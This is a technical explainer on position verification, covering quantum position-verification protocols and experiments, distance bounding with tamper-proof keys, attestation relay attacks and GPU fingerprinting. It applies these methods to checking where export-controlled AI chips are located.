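The theorem covers almost every function chosen at random, but random functions are hard to use because the prover needs a table with an entry for every pair of strings. For 1,000-bit strings, that means 2^2000 entries. More recent proofs give similar limits for simple functions, such as multiplying the strings bit by bit and adding up the results.

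Researchers also differ in which of the attackers' resources they count. Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe earlier linear limits as applying to quantum memory, classical memory and classical communication combined in *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*. If classical memory and communication are not counted, they know of no proof that the gap between the attackers' qubits and the honest prover's grows faster than the logarithm of the message length. Their own limit is half that logarithm minus a constant, so protecting against one more qubit requires messages four times as long.

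Moreno-Cuadrado, Palazuelos and Perez-Garcia (2026), in *Exponential lower bounds for low-degree strategies in position-based quantum cryptography*, count all the classical and quantum resources that attackers use. For a task on two systems of *N* qubits each, known general attacks need a number of qubits exponential in *N*, while the best unconditional lower bound is a fraction of *N*. They prove an exponential lower bound for a restricted class of attacks, in which the colluders' first step depends on the task in a mathematically simple way. The class includes attacks based on port-based teleportation, and an attack that needs less than exponential resources, if one exists, must fall outside it.

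Most lower bounds on the entanglement colluders need apply only to specially constructed tasks. In *Scrambling leads to entanglement cost in NLQC*, Hasegawa and May (2026) found one that can be calculated for any reversible quantum operation. An operation *scrambles* information if it spreads the contents of one input over both outputs, so that neither output alone contains them. Hasegawa and May showed that colluders need no entanglement exactly when the operation doesn't scramble, and that otherwise the amount they need is at least half the value of a standard measure of scrambling. That value is at most twice the number of qubits in one input, so this method can't prove that an attack needs exponentially large amounts of entanglement.

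### Asking at an unpredictable time

The general attack assumes that the colluders know when each challenge might arrive. *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification* describes a scheme in which they don't. The verifiers send the prover a photon to store. A randomly chosen verifier asks for it back at a random time, and the prover returns it immediately.

Suppose the colluder at 300 km holds the photon. If A asks for it, that colluder can return it. If B asks, the colluder at 500 km has to return it before the colluder at 300 km can have heard about the request. When the request time is known, the colluders need only one entangled pair, which they use to teleport the photon to 500 km if A hasn't asked for it. When the time is unknown, they must do this at every moment when a request could come, and each transfer uses up another pair, whereas the honest prover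 only has to wait for the request.

If time is perfectly continuous, there are infinitely many such moments, and no finite amount of entanglement is enough for the colluders. Real clocks have a limited number of distinguishable ticks, so the colluders need a finite number of entangled pairs, but that number can exceed the honest side's resources by any chosen polynomial factor. A more precise clock makes the scheme more secure without adding to the prover's work.

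The theorem guarantees very little protection per round, though. Its bound uses a base of 1 − 10⁻⁷, so guaranteeing that the colluders' chance is below one in a million takes more than 138 million rounds. The prover also needs a quantum memory, and the photon must return without extra delay. If colluders can respond faster than the honest prover, the possible request times must be farther apart, which leaves fewer of them. In more than one dimension, the verifiers must move to suit the position they are checking.

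### Relying on a hash function

Unruh's 2014 scheme limits how much the colluders can compute but not how much entanglement they can share. A sends *n* photons and a random string *x*₁, and B sends a random string *x*₂. The prover XORs the strings, hashes the result with a cryptographic hash function, and uses the output bits as the measurement settings for the photons.

Without the hash, the colluders could teleport the photons and correct the results, as in the simple scheme. The hash requires both strings, and nobody away from *P* can have both by time *T*, so no colluder can calculate the settings by then. In the *random oracle model*, which treats the hash as a black box with random outputs, the settings can be treated as unchosen until that time. Once a colluder can calculate them, it is too late for the two sides to exchange messages before their deadlines. Both sides would have to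 get the right bits from separate systems, which is impossible for the same reason as in the scheme without entanglement.

If the strings have ℓ bits and the colluders evaluate the hash at most *q* times, their chance of success with no tolerated errors is at most

0.854^*n* + 2*q* × 2^(−ℓ/2).

With 100 photons, 256-bit strings and 2^80 evaluations, that is about one in 7.5 million. The scheme tolerates error rates up to 3.7%.

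A real hash function is a public circuit, not a black box, so the general attack still applies to it in principle. The colluders would have to compute the whole hash within their teleported computation, and nobody knows how to do that with a practical amount of entanglement. The proof rules out only attacks that treat the hash as a black box, so a shortcut that exploits its internal structure could still exist.

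In three dimensions, Unruh found that analyzing all the colluders at a single moment gives a poor guarantee. With four verifiers evenly spaced around *P*, a device's position could still be off by up to about 38% of the distance from *P* to a verifier. Unruh's full proof obtains a tighter result by analyzing each location at its own time, since colluders farther from *P* learn the settings later.

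### Classical messages and a quantum prover

Even if the theory is sound, sending photons is difficult in practice. Many get lost, and the verifier has to aim them, because broadcasting copies in all directions would give one to each colluder. *Beating Classical Impossibility of Position Verification* (Liu, Liu and Qian, 2021) proposes a scheme in which all the messages are classical and the prover makes its own uncopyable quantum state.

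The scheme uses a function that sends exactly two inputs to each output. The function is easy to compute, but only someone with a secret *trapdoor* can find both inputs. The exchange has four steps:

1. A sends the prover a description of the function and keeps the trapdoor.
2. The prover applies the function to a combination of all possible inputs and measures the output, *y*. Its quantum state is now a combination of the two inputs that give *y*. It sends *y* to the verifiers immediately.
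3. A random bit from B arrives slightly later. If it is 0, the prover measures the state directly and gets one of the two inputs. If it is 1, the prover uses a different measurement and gets a string that has an even number of 1s in the places where the two inputs differ.
4. The verifiers use the trapdoor to check the answer, and also check that both of them received it on time.

For example, if the inputs are 0110 and 1010, they differ in the first two places. The answer to a challenge of 1 could then be 1101 or 0010, but not 1000.

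The prover must send *y* before it learns B's bit. Otherwise a colluder could run the procedure twice, once for each possible bit, and send both sets of answers to the other colluder. They would then use the set that matched B's bit.

The security proof assumes that no efficient quantum computer can answer both challenges for the same *y* with probability noticeably above one half. This follows from the hardness of *Learning with Errors*, the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. Suppose each colluder can correctly answer challenge 0 with probability at least *p*₀ and challenge 1 with probability at least *p*₁. If one answered challenge 0 and the other answered challenge 1, both would be right with probability at least *p*₀ + *p*₁ − 1. This can't exceed one half, so *p*₀ + *p*₁ is at most 3/2. In the real protocol both receive the same random challenge, so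 their average success probability is at most 3/4.

Running many copies in parallel makes the chance negligible. Running them one after another doesn't, because the colluders could create entanglement during one run and use it in the next. Liu and colleagues proved three versions of the result:

| Assumption | Entanglement the colluders may share |
|---|---|
| Learning with Errors is hard for polynomial-time attackers | None |
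| It is hard even for subexponential-time attackers | A limited amount |
| It is hard for polynomial-time attackers, and the hash is a random oracle | No set limit |

They also showed that any secure scheme with only classical messages must require the prover to do something no classical computer can do efficiently, because otherwise the attack on the Vanilla model would still work.

However, the prover needs a fault-tolerant quantum computer. *Classical Verifier Position Verification from Non-Local Games* (Kon, Kaleoglu and Chakraborty, 2026) avoids this by using several simpler devices that share entangled pairs. In the basic version, two devices play a game that quantum players can win 85.4% of the time and classical players at most 75%. The devices receive their questions as hashed pieces from several verifiers and return their answers to all of them. The devices can be close together,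 and the scheme could confirm that they are all inside a particular data centre. The security proof again uses the random oracle model and holds only for certain arrangements of devices and verifiers. Physicists have demonstrated the necessary sources and measurements, but not the complete protocol.

### Lost photons

A prover that loses a photon can't answer, so the verifiers have to tolerate missing replies. In the two-setting schemes, colluders can exploit this with a simple attack that needs no entanglement. They measure each photon in a random setting and tell each other the result. They answer when they guessed the setting correctly, and otherwise claim the photon was lost. They make no errors and appear to lose half the photons, so the scheme is insecure if more than half go missing. Even in very clear fibre that loses 0.142 decibels per kilometre, half the photons disappear within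 about 21 kilometres.

A random guess at one of *m* measurement settings is right with probability 1/*m*, so adding settings lets the verifiers tolerate more loss. *Efficient Multi-basis Quantum Position Verification Secure against Generalized Adversaries* (Kon, Primaatmaja and colleagues, 2026) showed that the prover can use many settings while the verifier prepares only six kinds of photon. The paper also identified gaps in earlier security proofs, which assumed that the colluders shared no random numbers and that their reported losses didn't depend on the verifiers' strings. Without those assumptions, the scheme tolerates considerably less loss.

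A 2025 paper in *Physical Review Letters* introduced a more complete solution, in which the prover must announce whether a photon has arrived before learning the setting, so colluders can no longer discard the rounds in which they guessed wrong. Security then depends on the number of photons that arrive, however many are lost on the way. The original version needed many successive rounds, but Escolà-Farràs and colleagues extended it to a single exchange with many photons. They also corrected the earlier proof, which had overlooked how a successful announcement changes the probabilities of the verifiers' strings. The prover still has to detect a photon without disturbing its polarisation, which is much harder than measuring it.

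In *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks*, Kon, Bigagli and colleagues (2026) avoid that step by having the prover create entangled photon pairs, keep one photon of each pair and send the other to a verifier. If the photon sent to the verifier is lost, the verifier discards the round. This is safe because the verifier's detector registers or misses the photon before any information about the setting could have reached the detector from *P*. Losses inside the prover's own equipment still count against the prover.

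### The NIST experiment

Kavuri and colleagues, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners, published their experiment in *Nature* on 18 November 2026. They placed two verifier stations 195.1 m apart on NIST's campus in Boulder, Colorado, with the prover almost on the line between them, 92.8 m from station B.

In each trial, equipment at station A tried to create an entangled pair of photons. One photon stayed in a loop of fibre at A while the other travelled to the prover. Each verifier sent the prover one random bit through a fast coaxial cable. The prover XORed the two bits to choose one of two polarisation settings, measured its photon and returned the result to both verifiers. Station A measured the photon in the loop using its own random setting.

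The verifiers then performed a *Bell test*, which compares the results from the two photons over many trials. If the photons carried instructions fixed in advance, their results could match only up to a certain limit. Entangled photons can exceed this limit, but a colluder who tries to share one photon's correlations between two places weakens them. The test was *loophole-free*, meaning no signal could pass between the two measurements in time to influence them, and the analysis included trials in which a photon was lost. The detection efficiency was above 81%, compared with a required minimum of about 67%. The verifiers don't have to trust the photon source or the measuring devices, since faulty or rigged equipment would fail the test.

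The system ran 250,000 trials per second. In runs of about two minutes, designed to detect colluding attackers who shared no prior entanglement, the prover passed 224 of 232 times. In four-minute runs that allowed for attackers with a little entanglement, it passed 102 of 103 times. The researchers set the attackers' chance of passing at no more than 1 in 2^64.

The timing confined the prover to about 79 m of the line between the verifiers. The headline result, a region 2.47 times smaller than the classical one, comes from dividing 195.1 m, the full distance between the verifiers, by 79 m. A classical protocol can't confine the prover to less than that full distance, even with equipment that has no delay, because colluders beside the two verifiers can imitate a prover anywhere between them. The quantum protocol rules out these colluders but doesn't make the timing more precise. If the verifiers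 knew that only one device was answering, classical messages with the same delays would also locate it to within 79 m.

The ratio also depends on how far apart the verifiers are. With the same delays and verifiers twice as far apart, it would be nearly 5. Kavuri and colleagues also compared their system with a classical one that has the same delays, and found that the possible volume was 4.53 times smaller. (For length, they print 4.48, but their formulas give 274 m divided by 79 m, or about 3.5.)

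The experiment's main weakness is its assumed limit on the attackers' entanglement. Kavuri and colleagues measured entanglement by its *robustness*, which is 0 for unentangled photons and 1 for a perfect pair. For the four-minute runs, they assumed that the attackers' average was at most 0.000008 per trial. The source was designed to provide 0.002, or 250 times as much, and two pairs of qubits with that much entanglement could break the protocol. The team calculates that with 229-bit challenges and six times as many trials, attackers would need at least one three-level quantum system per trial.

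### Weak laser pulses in Hefei

Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States*, used longer challenges and a simpler light source. Their team at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), in Hefei, connected the prover to two verifiers through 978.4 m and 981.2 m of hollow-core fibre, in which light travels almost as fast as in a vacuum. Global Times' *Chinese researchers achieve provably secure quantum-secure positioning, first experimental validation* (2026) reports that the work was published in *Nature Physics*, and gives the same error rate, precision and concluding sentence as the preprint.

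The team used very weak laser pulses instead of single photons. Some pulses contain no photon and others contain several, which an attacker could separate and measure with different settings. In the security analysis, the team therefore assumed that attackers always succeed when a pulse has more than one photon, and set the pass mark high enough to allow for this.

Each verifier sent 20 bits per round. The prover took 117 nanoseconds to look up the setting in a randomly filled table of 2^40 bits, about one terabit. It detected about 70% of the photons sent to it, and 0.27% of its answers were wrong. At 2 million rounds per second, the required 10^7 rounds take five seconds. Delays in the table, fibre, optical switch and detector add up to about 250 nanoseconds, which limits the precision to 74.3 m along the line.

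Fan-Yuan and colleagues estimate that attackers need *n*/4 − 5 entangled qubits per round, where *n* is the total number of challenge bits. With 40 bits, they would need only five, but would have to supply them 2 million times a second. Raising the requirement by one qubit takes four more bits, which makes the table 16 times larger. The setup is also limited because it used spools of fibre to simulate distance, according to Kavuri and colleagues.

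### From a line to a data centre

Kon, Bigagli and colleagues, from JPMorganChase and the quantum-networking company Qunnect, tested their loss-tolerant scheme over about 60 m with commercial equipment. The prover detected 20% of its photons, and 1.2% of its answers were wrong. It passed after 22 minutes of data collection, and the calculated chance of an attacker passing was 1 in 100.

The theory behind this scheme covers entangled attackers, but the demonstration assumes that they repeat the same attack in every round and have little access to the function that chooses the setting. The second assumption is strong, because each verifier sent only four bits and the function's table has 256 entries. The timing limits were 58.1 m from one verifier and 64.6 m from the other. Together with the published comparison ratio, these limits imply that the prover could be anywhere within a 56 m stretch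 of the 66 m between the verifiers.

| | NIST | USTC | JPMorganChase and Qunnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge bits from each verifier | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| Time for one check | 2 or 4 minutes | 5 seconds | 22 minutes |
| Distance between verifiers | 195 m | 1,960 m of fibre | 66 m |
| Possible positions along the line | 79 m | 74 m | 56 m |
| Possible positions across the line | 190 m | 540 m | 100 m |
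| Limit on attackers' entanglement | Robustness of 0.000008 per trial | About 5 qubits per round | No fixed limit, but the same attack every round |

The widths across the line between the two verifiers follow from the timing limits, assuming straight paths and no other verifiers. They are larger than the lengths along it because a device that moves sideways from the line gets only slightly farther from both verifiers. The same thing happens near the edge of a triangle in verifiable multilateration. To pick out one building, an operator would need shorter delays or verifiers in other directions.

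Kavuri and colleagues expect that existing technology could reduce the combined delay below 30 nanoseconds, or about 9 m along the line. Faster optical switches could shorten a check to about a second. Over a city, however, the classical signals would need a direct radio or laser path, because buried cables rarely run straight. The photons could use ordinary cables, but the prover and a verifier would need a quantum network to share entanglement over longer distances. According to 央广网's *科学家利用量子纠缠特性首次完成位置验证* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio broadcaster, practical use could be more than ten years away.

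A data centre would also need a quantum receiver on site, which currently requires fast optical switches and, in the NIST and USTC designs, superconducting detectors. A successful check locates only the receiver. An operator could install it in the declared building and keep the computers elsewhere, so the verifiers would need separate evidence that the computers are there too.

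## Provers with a secret key that cannot be copied

The verifiers could also defeat colluding provers by issuing every prover, in advance, the tamper-proof hardware that Chandran and colleagues mentioned. This approach needs neither quantum signals nor a limit on memory, and many processors already have a key built in at the factory.

### Why helpers cannot shorten the path

An *unclonable key* is a secret held in one physical device that nobody can read out or copy. Suppose such a device is at point *p*, at distance *d*ᵢ from verifier *i*. The verifier sends a fresh random challenge and accepts only a reply that depends on both the challenge and the key. The holder may have helpers anywhere, but none of them can compute the reply. Information about the challenge therefore has to reach the device, and information about the reply has to come back. A route through helpers is never shorter than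 the straight line, so the round-trip time *t*ᵢ and the distance bound *b*ᵢ satisfy

*t*ᵢ ≥ 2*d*ᵢ/*c* and *b*ᵢ = *ct*ᵢ/2 ≥ *d*ᵢ,

where *c* is the speed of light. This holds for every verifier with the same *p*, which was not true when each verifier could be talking to a different copy. Any false position inside the verifiers' triangle is closer than *p* to at least one of them, and the bound from that verifier will be too large to fit. The triangle guarantee for a lone prover therefore applies again, however many helpers the holder has.

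In the earlier example, the verifiers are at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), in kilometres, and a prover at (2, 3) claims to be at (4, 4). Suppose the prover has a helper beside every verifier. The helper at (10, 0) receives the challenge at once, but has to send it 8.54 km to the prover and wait for the answer to return. The reply takes 57.0 microseconds, while a prover at (4, 4) would need only 48.1. The reply is therefore 8.9 microseconds late, the same as it would be without helpers.

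Helpers can still add delay, so positions outside the triangle remain unreliable. They can also relay messages by radio, so the verifiers should still assume that messages travel at the vacuum speed of light.

The verifiers can also subtract the device's minimum processing time from the measured round trip. Only the keyed device can compute the reply, so the speed of an attacker's own hardware doesn't matter. If the device always takes at least 100 microseconds, subtracting this tightens the bound by 15 km. The minimum has to allow for a holder who runs the device faster than its normal speed.

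The verifiers must also check that the same key produced all the replies. An *attestation* is a statement that a chip signs with a built-in key to prove which chip it is and what software it runs. Some schemes hide the chip's identity. Puddu (2023), in *Understanding the Capabilities of Privileged Attackers Against Trusted Execution Environments*, describes one from Intel whose signatures identify only a group of chips, such as a manufacturing batch. Three chips from one batch, each beside a different verifier, could fake a position just as three copies of one key could. The scheme has a "linkable" mode that prevents this by revealing whether two signatures came from the same chip.

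### What the device has to guarantee

If the holder can extract the key, every copy can answer its nearest verifier and the guarantee no longer holds. The copies need not be chips, because ordinary software with an extracted key can imitate a security chip perfectly (Parno, 2008, *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*). *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers with physical access to a machine have already extracted attestation keys from commercial processors. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a stronger design, which puts the chip in an enclosure that wipes the private key when it detects tampering. They want it to withstand attacks by states, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

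A secure key doesn't help if the timed reply doesn't depend on it. Because signing is slow, a verifier might time a plain ping and ask for a signature afterwards. A helper near the verifier can then answer the ping and forward the signature challenge to the real device 5,000 km away, making the device appear nearby. Timing the signature itself prevents this attack but gives a useless bound, because the security chips that Parno considered took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to go round the Earth almost four times, and the time varied considerably. The device should instead use its key before the timed phase to prepare short answers, as in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, or answer with temporary secrets that it has told no one.

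If the device gives its holder both of Hancke and Kuhn's registers of prepared answers in advance, terrorist fraud is still possible, even though the key stays hidden. The device must therefore release the answers one bit at a time, and only in response to a challenge.

Whether it does so depends on its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. A holder who can change the firmware can make it export the registers or send replies early. Putting the key in a separate protected circuit doesn't help if that circuit will compute whatever the holder's software requests. Petrie and colleagues' design includes a second processor, between the AI chip and the outside world, that can enforce rules on the chip. Depending on its setup, anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could control those rules. For checking location, the owner must not be able to change the part that answers the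 verifier.

A holder who cannot read the device's key, obtain its replies early or change its firmware can still move the device and control the messages going in and out. An outsider who relays messages to someone else's honest device has the same control over its messages. A dishonest holder therefore has no more power over the protocol than an outside relay attacker, and a protocol that resists mafia fraud stops both.

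Honest firmware also permits authenticated ranging, which Čapkun and Hubaux recommended only for trusted provers. The holder can't alter the processing time that the chip reports, but can make it inaccurate by supplying a clock signal that runs too fast. If the clock runs 1% fast, a calculation that the chip records as 100 milliseconds really takes about 99, and the chip appears about 150 km closer than it is. The chip therefore needs a clock that the holder can't control.

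### The secure hardware model

Kılınç and Vaudenay (2018), in *Formal Analysis of Distance Bounding with Secure Hardware*, proved a theorem based on this reasoning. Their *secure hardware model* separates the device that has the key from its holder, the person or software that operates it. The device always follows its program and communicates only with its holder. The holder knows no secret key and may be dishonest.

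An attack succeeds if the verifier accepts a key when the hardware containing it is too far away. A protocol is secure if dishonest holders and outsiders have a negligible chance of succeeding, even when they work together or exploit honest devices near the verifier. This definition covers distance fraud, mafia fraud, distance hijacking and terrorist fraud. Earlier definitions had to exclude provers who give away their keys, because no protocol can prevent this without protected hardware.

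The main theorem concerns what happens if the hardware's program runs by itself as the prover. The full protocol is secure exactly when this program resists mafia fraud. The proof has two short parts:

- A dishonest holder has no secret, so an outsider could do everything that the holder does. Any successful attack by the holder is therefore also a mafia fraud against the hardware.
- A holder can carry out any attack that an outsider can. If mafia fraud works against the hardware, the full protocol is therefore insecure.

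Every step that security depends on must therefore run inside the hardware. If a phone's security chip passes Hancke and Kuhn's registers to an app, which then answers the challenges, the chip fails the test because, on its own, it would output both registers to anyone on request. The holder's software can still do other work, such as encrypting messages to protect the holder's privacy.

The theorem permits simpler protocols, because the verifier no longer needs to defend against a prover who knows the key. Kılınç and Vaudenay's design for *n* rounds works like this:

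1. The hardware and the verifier exchange nonces.
2. Both use the shared key and the nonces to compute 2*n* bits. The first *n* are the challenges and the rest are the replies.
3. In each round, the verifier sends the next challenge. If it is the one the hardware expects, the hardware returns the next reply. Otherwise, it abandons the run.
4. The verifier checks the replies and their timing.

A prover who knew the key could predict everything and send all the replies early. Protected hardware prevents its holder from making these predictions. If an attacker questions the hardware in advance, it stops replying after the first wrong guess.

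Kılınç and Vaudenay put the attacker's chance of success at 3/2^(*n* + 1), plus negligible terms. That is too low if the attacker has time to question the hardware about every round before the verifier begins. With two rounds, their formula gives 3/8. But the attacker has a 1/4 chance of guessing both challenges and learning both replies. There is another 1/4 chance that only the second guess is wrong, which leaves one reply to guess. If the first guess is wrong, which happens half the time, the attacker has to guess both replies. The total is

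1/4 + (1/4 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 1/4) = 1/2.

For *n* rounds, the same calculation gives the attacker a (*n*/2 + 1) × (1/2)^*n* chance of success, as in Avoine and Tchamkerten's tree protocol. Keeping that chance below one in a million then takes 24 rounds instead of 21. The hardware still stores only 48 bits, far fewer than the tree needs. However, a single corrupted challenge ends the run, so if noise corrupts 1% of challenges, about 21% of honest runs fail.

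One version of the protocol uses the hardware's public key instead of a shared secret. Before the timed phase, the verifier picks the challenges and replies at random, encrypts them and a nonce from the hardware with the public key, and sends the result. Only the device with the matching secret key can decrypt it, and the device can take as long as it needs.

Kılınç and Vaudenay acknowledge that real hardware may leak its key, but they consider tamper resistance a more reliable assumption than an attacker's unwillingness to share a key. If tamper resistance fails, their protocols still protect an honest holder from outsiders but no longer protect the verifier from a dishonest holder.

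### Attestation relayed from another machine

Ordinary attestation does not satisfy these conditions, because it proves what a chip is running but not where the chip is. Parno described a *cuckoo attack* that exploits this on computers with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that measures and reports on a computer's software. Malware on the user's computer forwards the user's attestation requests to a TPM in a machine the attacker controls. That TPM responds correctly, and its certificate shows it is genuine. The user concludes that their computer is safe and enters a password, which the malware steals.

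Relaying works even when the distant chip is neither faulty nor hacked. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik, 2020) explains that an honest chip cannot distinguish a relayed request from a direct one. Connecting the verifier by cable doesn't solve the problem, because software on the connected machine can still forward the messages. Even if the chip answers only requests that arrive by cable, an accomplice can plug a cable into the distant machine. The paper therefore uses a live fingerprint as the challenge, since an attacker would struggle to reproduce a finger at another machine in time. That might suit a phone, but it requires a person beside the device.

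Attestation that identifies the individual chip doesn't prevent relaying either. Manufacturers install keys before anyone knows who will own each processor, so a buyer can't tell which key belongs in which machine. Puddu notes that an attacker who controls a machine while its owner registers it can substitute another machine's identity. A verifier that has recorded the right key will know which chip answered, but the chip could still be in another country.

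Several recent designs check that separate pieces of evidence come from the same machine. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), one protected program encrypts the verifier's nonce with a key specific to its machine, and another has to decrypt it. If an attacker relays the request to a different machine, decryption fails because the keys differ. Successful decryption shows that the two programs share a machine, but not where that machine is.

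Rezabek and colleagues connect the machine to a place by combining the processor's attestation with a statement from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. They tested this on Google Cloud. *TEE Anchor* (2026) similarly relies on an organisation to endorse its own machines, so both approaches require trust in the organisation that runs the data centre. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own hardware. That argument is reasonable when the provider's customers want the assurance, but it fails if the provider itself wants to hide where its machines are.

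### Checking that the right chip is nearby

*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a check in two stages. Attestation first establishes that a genuine chip exists, and a further test, such as measuring round-trip times, then establishes that the chip is in the machine being checked. Dhar, Puddu and colleagues (2018) built a system of this kind in *ProximiTEE*, and Puddu's thesis describes it in detail. A small trusted device plugs into a computer's USB port and checks an *enclave*, a protected program on an Intel processor:

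1. The USB device obtains an ordinary attestation, which includes a public key for the enclave.
2. It uses that key to set up an encrypted connection.
3. It sends a random number through the connection and times the reply, which must be the number plus one. It does this 50 times.
4. It accepts the enclave if at least 30% of the replies are correct and arrive within 186 microseconds.

The slow signature comes before the timing starts, but the timed replies still depend on a key. A relay can forward the encrypted messages but can't compute the timed replies.

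The team compared direct connections with simulated relays in tests totalling 20 million rounds. They favoured the attacker by using a network cable only 1 m long, assuming that computation took no time, and halving the measured network delay. Direct replies took 185 microseconds on average, and relayed ones took 264. From these measurements, Puddu calculates that an honest enclave passes with a probability of 99.9999977%, while a relay succeeds about 4 times in 10^34. Twenty million rounds are far too few to measure the second figure directly, so it depends on the delays in different rounds being independent.

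It also depends on the attacker's network equipment. Light can travel 28 km and back in 186 microseconds, so the speed of light alone only guarantees that the enclave is within 28 km, not that it is in the same building. Puddu acknowledges that the prototype can't detect every relay over the fastest data-centre links, which have delays of about 7 microseconds. The 28 km bound would be good enough for checking which city a machine is in.

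However, the test assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the computer. A dishonest owner could move the computer and the USB device together, and every reply would still arrive on time. To locate the computer, the verifier must know independently where the USB device is.

A successful test also applies only to the moment it takes place, so the USB device keeps sending about 83 challenges per second and closes the connection if it receives two very late replies within a short period.

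If an attacker has extracted an attestation key, a program on the local computer can imitate an enclave and pass any proximity test. Dhar and colleagues therefore designed a second version, in which the computer first boots a minimal operating system from the USB device. The device gives an enclave a new secret, which the processor encrypts so that other processors cannot recover it. As with the hardware that Chandran and colleagues imagined, the verifier's side must issue a secret in advance. An attestation key extracted from another chip no longer helps the attacker, but the scheme still fails if the owner can extract secrets from the processor being checked.

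### Recognising a GPU by its behaviour

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, by small manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. The verifier would measure each GPU before its sale and later have it repeat the measurement.

The measurement makes a GPU's many parallel processing units race to increase the same counter. Each unit records the number it finds, which shows when it got its turn. The order differs slightly from one GPU to another, and the numbers recorded over many rounds form a fingerprint. A number called a *seed* determines which part of each unit is used and how long it waits. Every seed produces a different fingerprint, so the holder can't reuse an old answer when the verifier sends a new seed.

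Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs through a cloud service and ran the test on each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, making 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the registered fingerprints and tried to match the other two. The closest registered fingerprint came from the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they ran the test twice and used the better match, they identified the right GPU every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

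This shows that the method can distinguish 24 honest GPUs, but not that it can reject a forgery, because the test always matched a GPU to the nearest registered fingerprint and the researchers did not try to imitate a GPU. They say the method needs larger trials, repeated attempts to break it, and tests of whether fingerprints change with age, temperature or transport.

Registration could also take a long time. A verifier that checked a GPU every day for five years would need 1,825 seeds. Measuring those seeds, with eight runs each, would take almost 12 hours per GPU.

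Timing is a more serious difficulty. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the verifier has to subtract the expected running time from the measured delay. A holder whose GPU finishes 1% sooner than expected can therefore be 4,350 km farther away without appearing late. Tee and Happel recognise that overclocking or more efficient code could give a holder this kind of margin.

A verifier that times a fast reply made with the chip's key, and uses the slower fingerprint only to confirm the chip's identity, is still vulnerable if the holder has extracted the key. A nearby device with a copy of the key can send the fast reply while the real GPU produces the fingerprint somewhere else. The fingerprint could replace the key only if it were fast enough to time.

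## What the results mean for locating AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but its officials have no reliable way to learn where a chip ends up after the sale. In the 2024 IAPS report, Brass and Aarne proposed using *landmarks*, which are trusted servers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a random challenge, the chip answers using its built-in key, and the round-trip time gives an upper bound on the chip's distance from the landmark. Tee and Happel observe that current schemes for locating AI chips identify them by a stored key because fingerprinting is still experimental.

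Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a later demonstration that used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks for Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia is developing its own version, which measures delays to servers that Nvidia runs. Avellar and co-author Erich Grunewald estimate that the chips' firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each.

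The industry disagrees about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives had told Bill Foster, a member of Congress, that the company could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account.

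*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours timed pings backed up by physical inspections over video inspections or asking owners to post chips back for checking. But it warns that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that policymakers have largely overlooked.

### Matching the theorem to a chip smuggler

The chip is the prover and the landmark is the verifier. The attacker is usually the chip's owner, who has moved it to a restricted country and wants it to appear to be elsewhere. If the key can't leave the chip, the owner can only relay messages to it, and the landmark can detect the extra distance by timing the reply.

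The theorem about colluding provers assumes conditions that differ from a smuggler's situation. The table compares the two, and the comparison is inferred from the proposals.

| Assumption in the Vanilla model | Does it hold for AI chips? |
|---|---|
| The prover has no key that the attackers lack | No, unless the owner has copied the chip's key |
| Attackers can put devices in many places | Yes, because anyone can rent servers near the landmarks |
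| The attackers' link is as fast as the verifiers' signals | Yes, because landmarks use the public internet and a private link can be faster |
| Attackers know where the verifiers are | Probably, because owners need the landmarks' addresses to connect |
| Attackers have no device at the claimed position | Usually not, because the owner often controls the declared building |

The theorem therefore doesn't apply while the key stays in one chip. If the owner has copied the key, cheating is even easier under the conditions in the last row than in the theorem. The theorem's colluders need at least two devices, but a smuggler could leave a single computer with the copied key in the declared data centre. That computer would answer every landmark correctly and on time, and the distance bounds would be correct for it rather than for the chip.

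The theorem matters against such a smuggler only if something keeps the copy out of the declared building, such as a guard who checks what goes in. Even then, copies placed around the building could imitate a chip inside it.

### Showing that a chip is not in China

Brass and Aarne distinguish finding out where a chip is from confirming that it isn't in a restricted country. Export enforcement mostly needs the second, which is much easier because a single distance bound is enough if it falls short of the nearest restricted territory. Grunewald told Transformer that the delay "can rule out that the chip is further away".

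Suppose a reply takes 2 milliseconds, and ignore for now the time the chip needs to compute it. The signal covers the distance twice, so the chip is within

200,000 km/s × 0.002 s ÷ 2 = 200 km

at fibre speed, or 300 km at the vacuum speed of light.

For a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, either figure is more than good enough. Grunewald names Malaysia as one of the countries from which smugglers re-export chips to China. The nearest substantial part of China, Hainan island, is about 1,870 km from Kuala Lumpur. Even at the vacuum speed of light, a reply within 12 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,800 km, so it can't be on Hainan. The reply doesn't show that the chip is in Malaysia, because a chip in Singapore could also reply in time.

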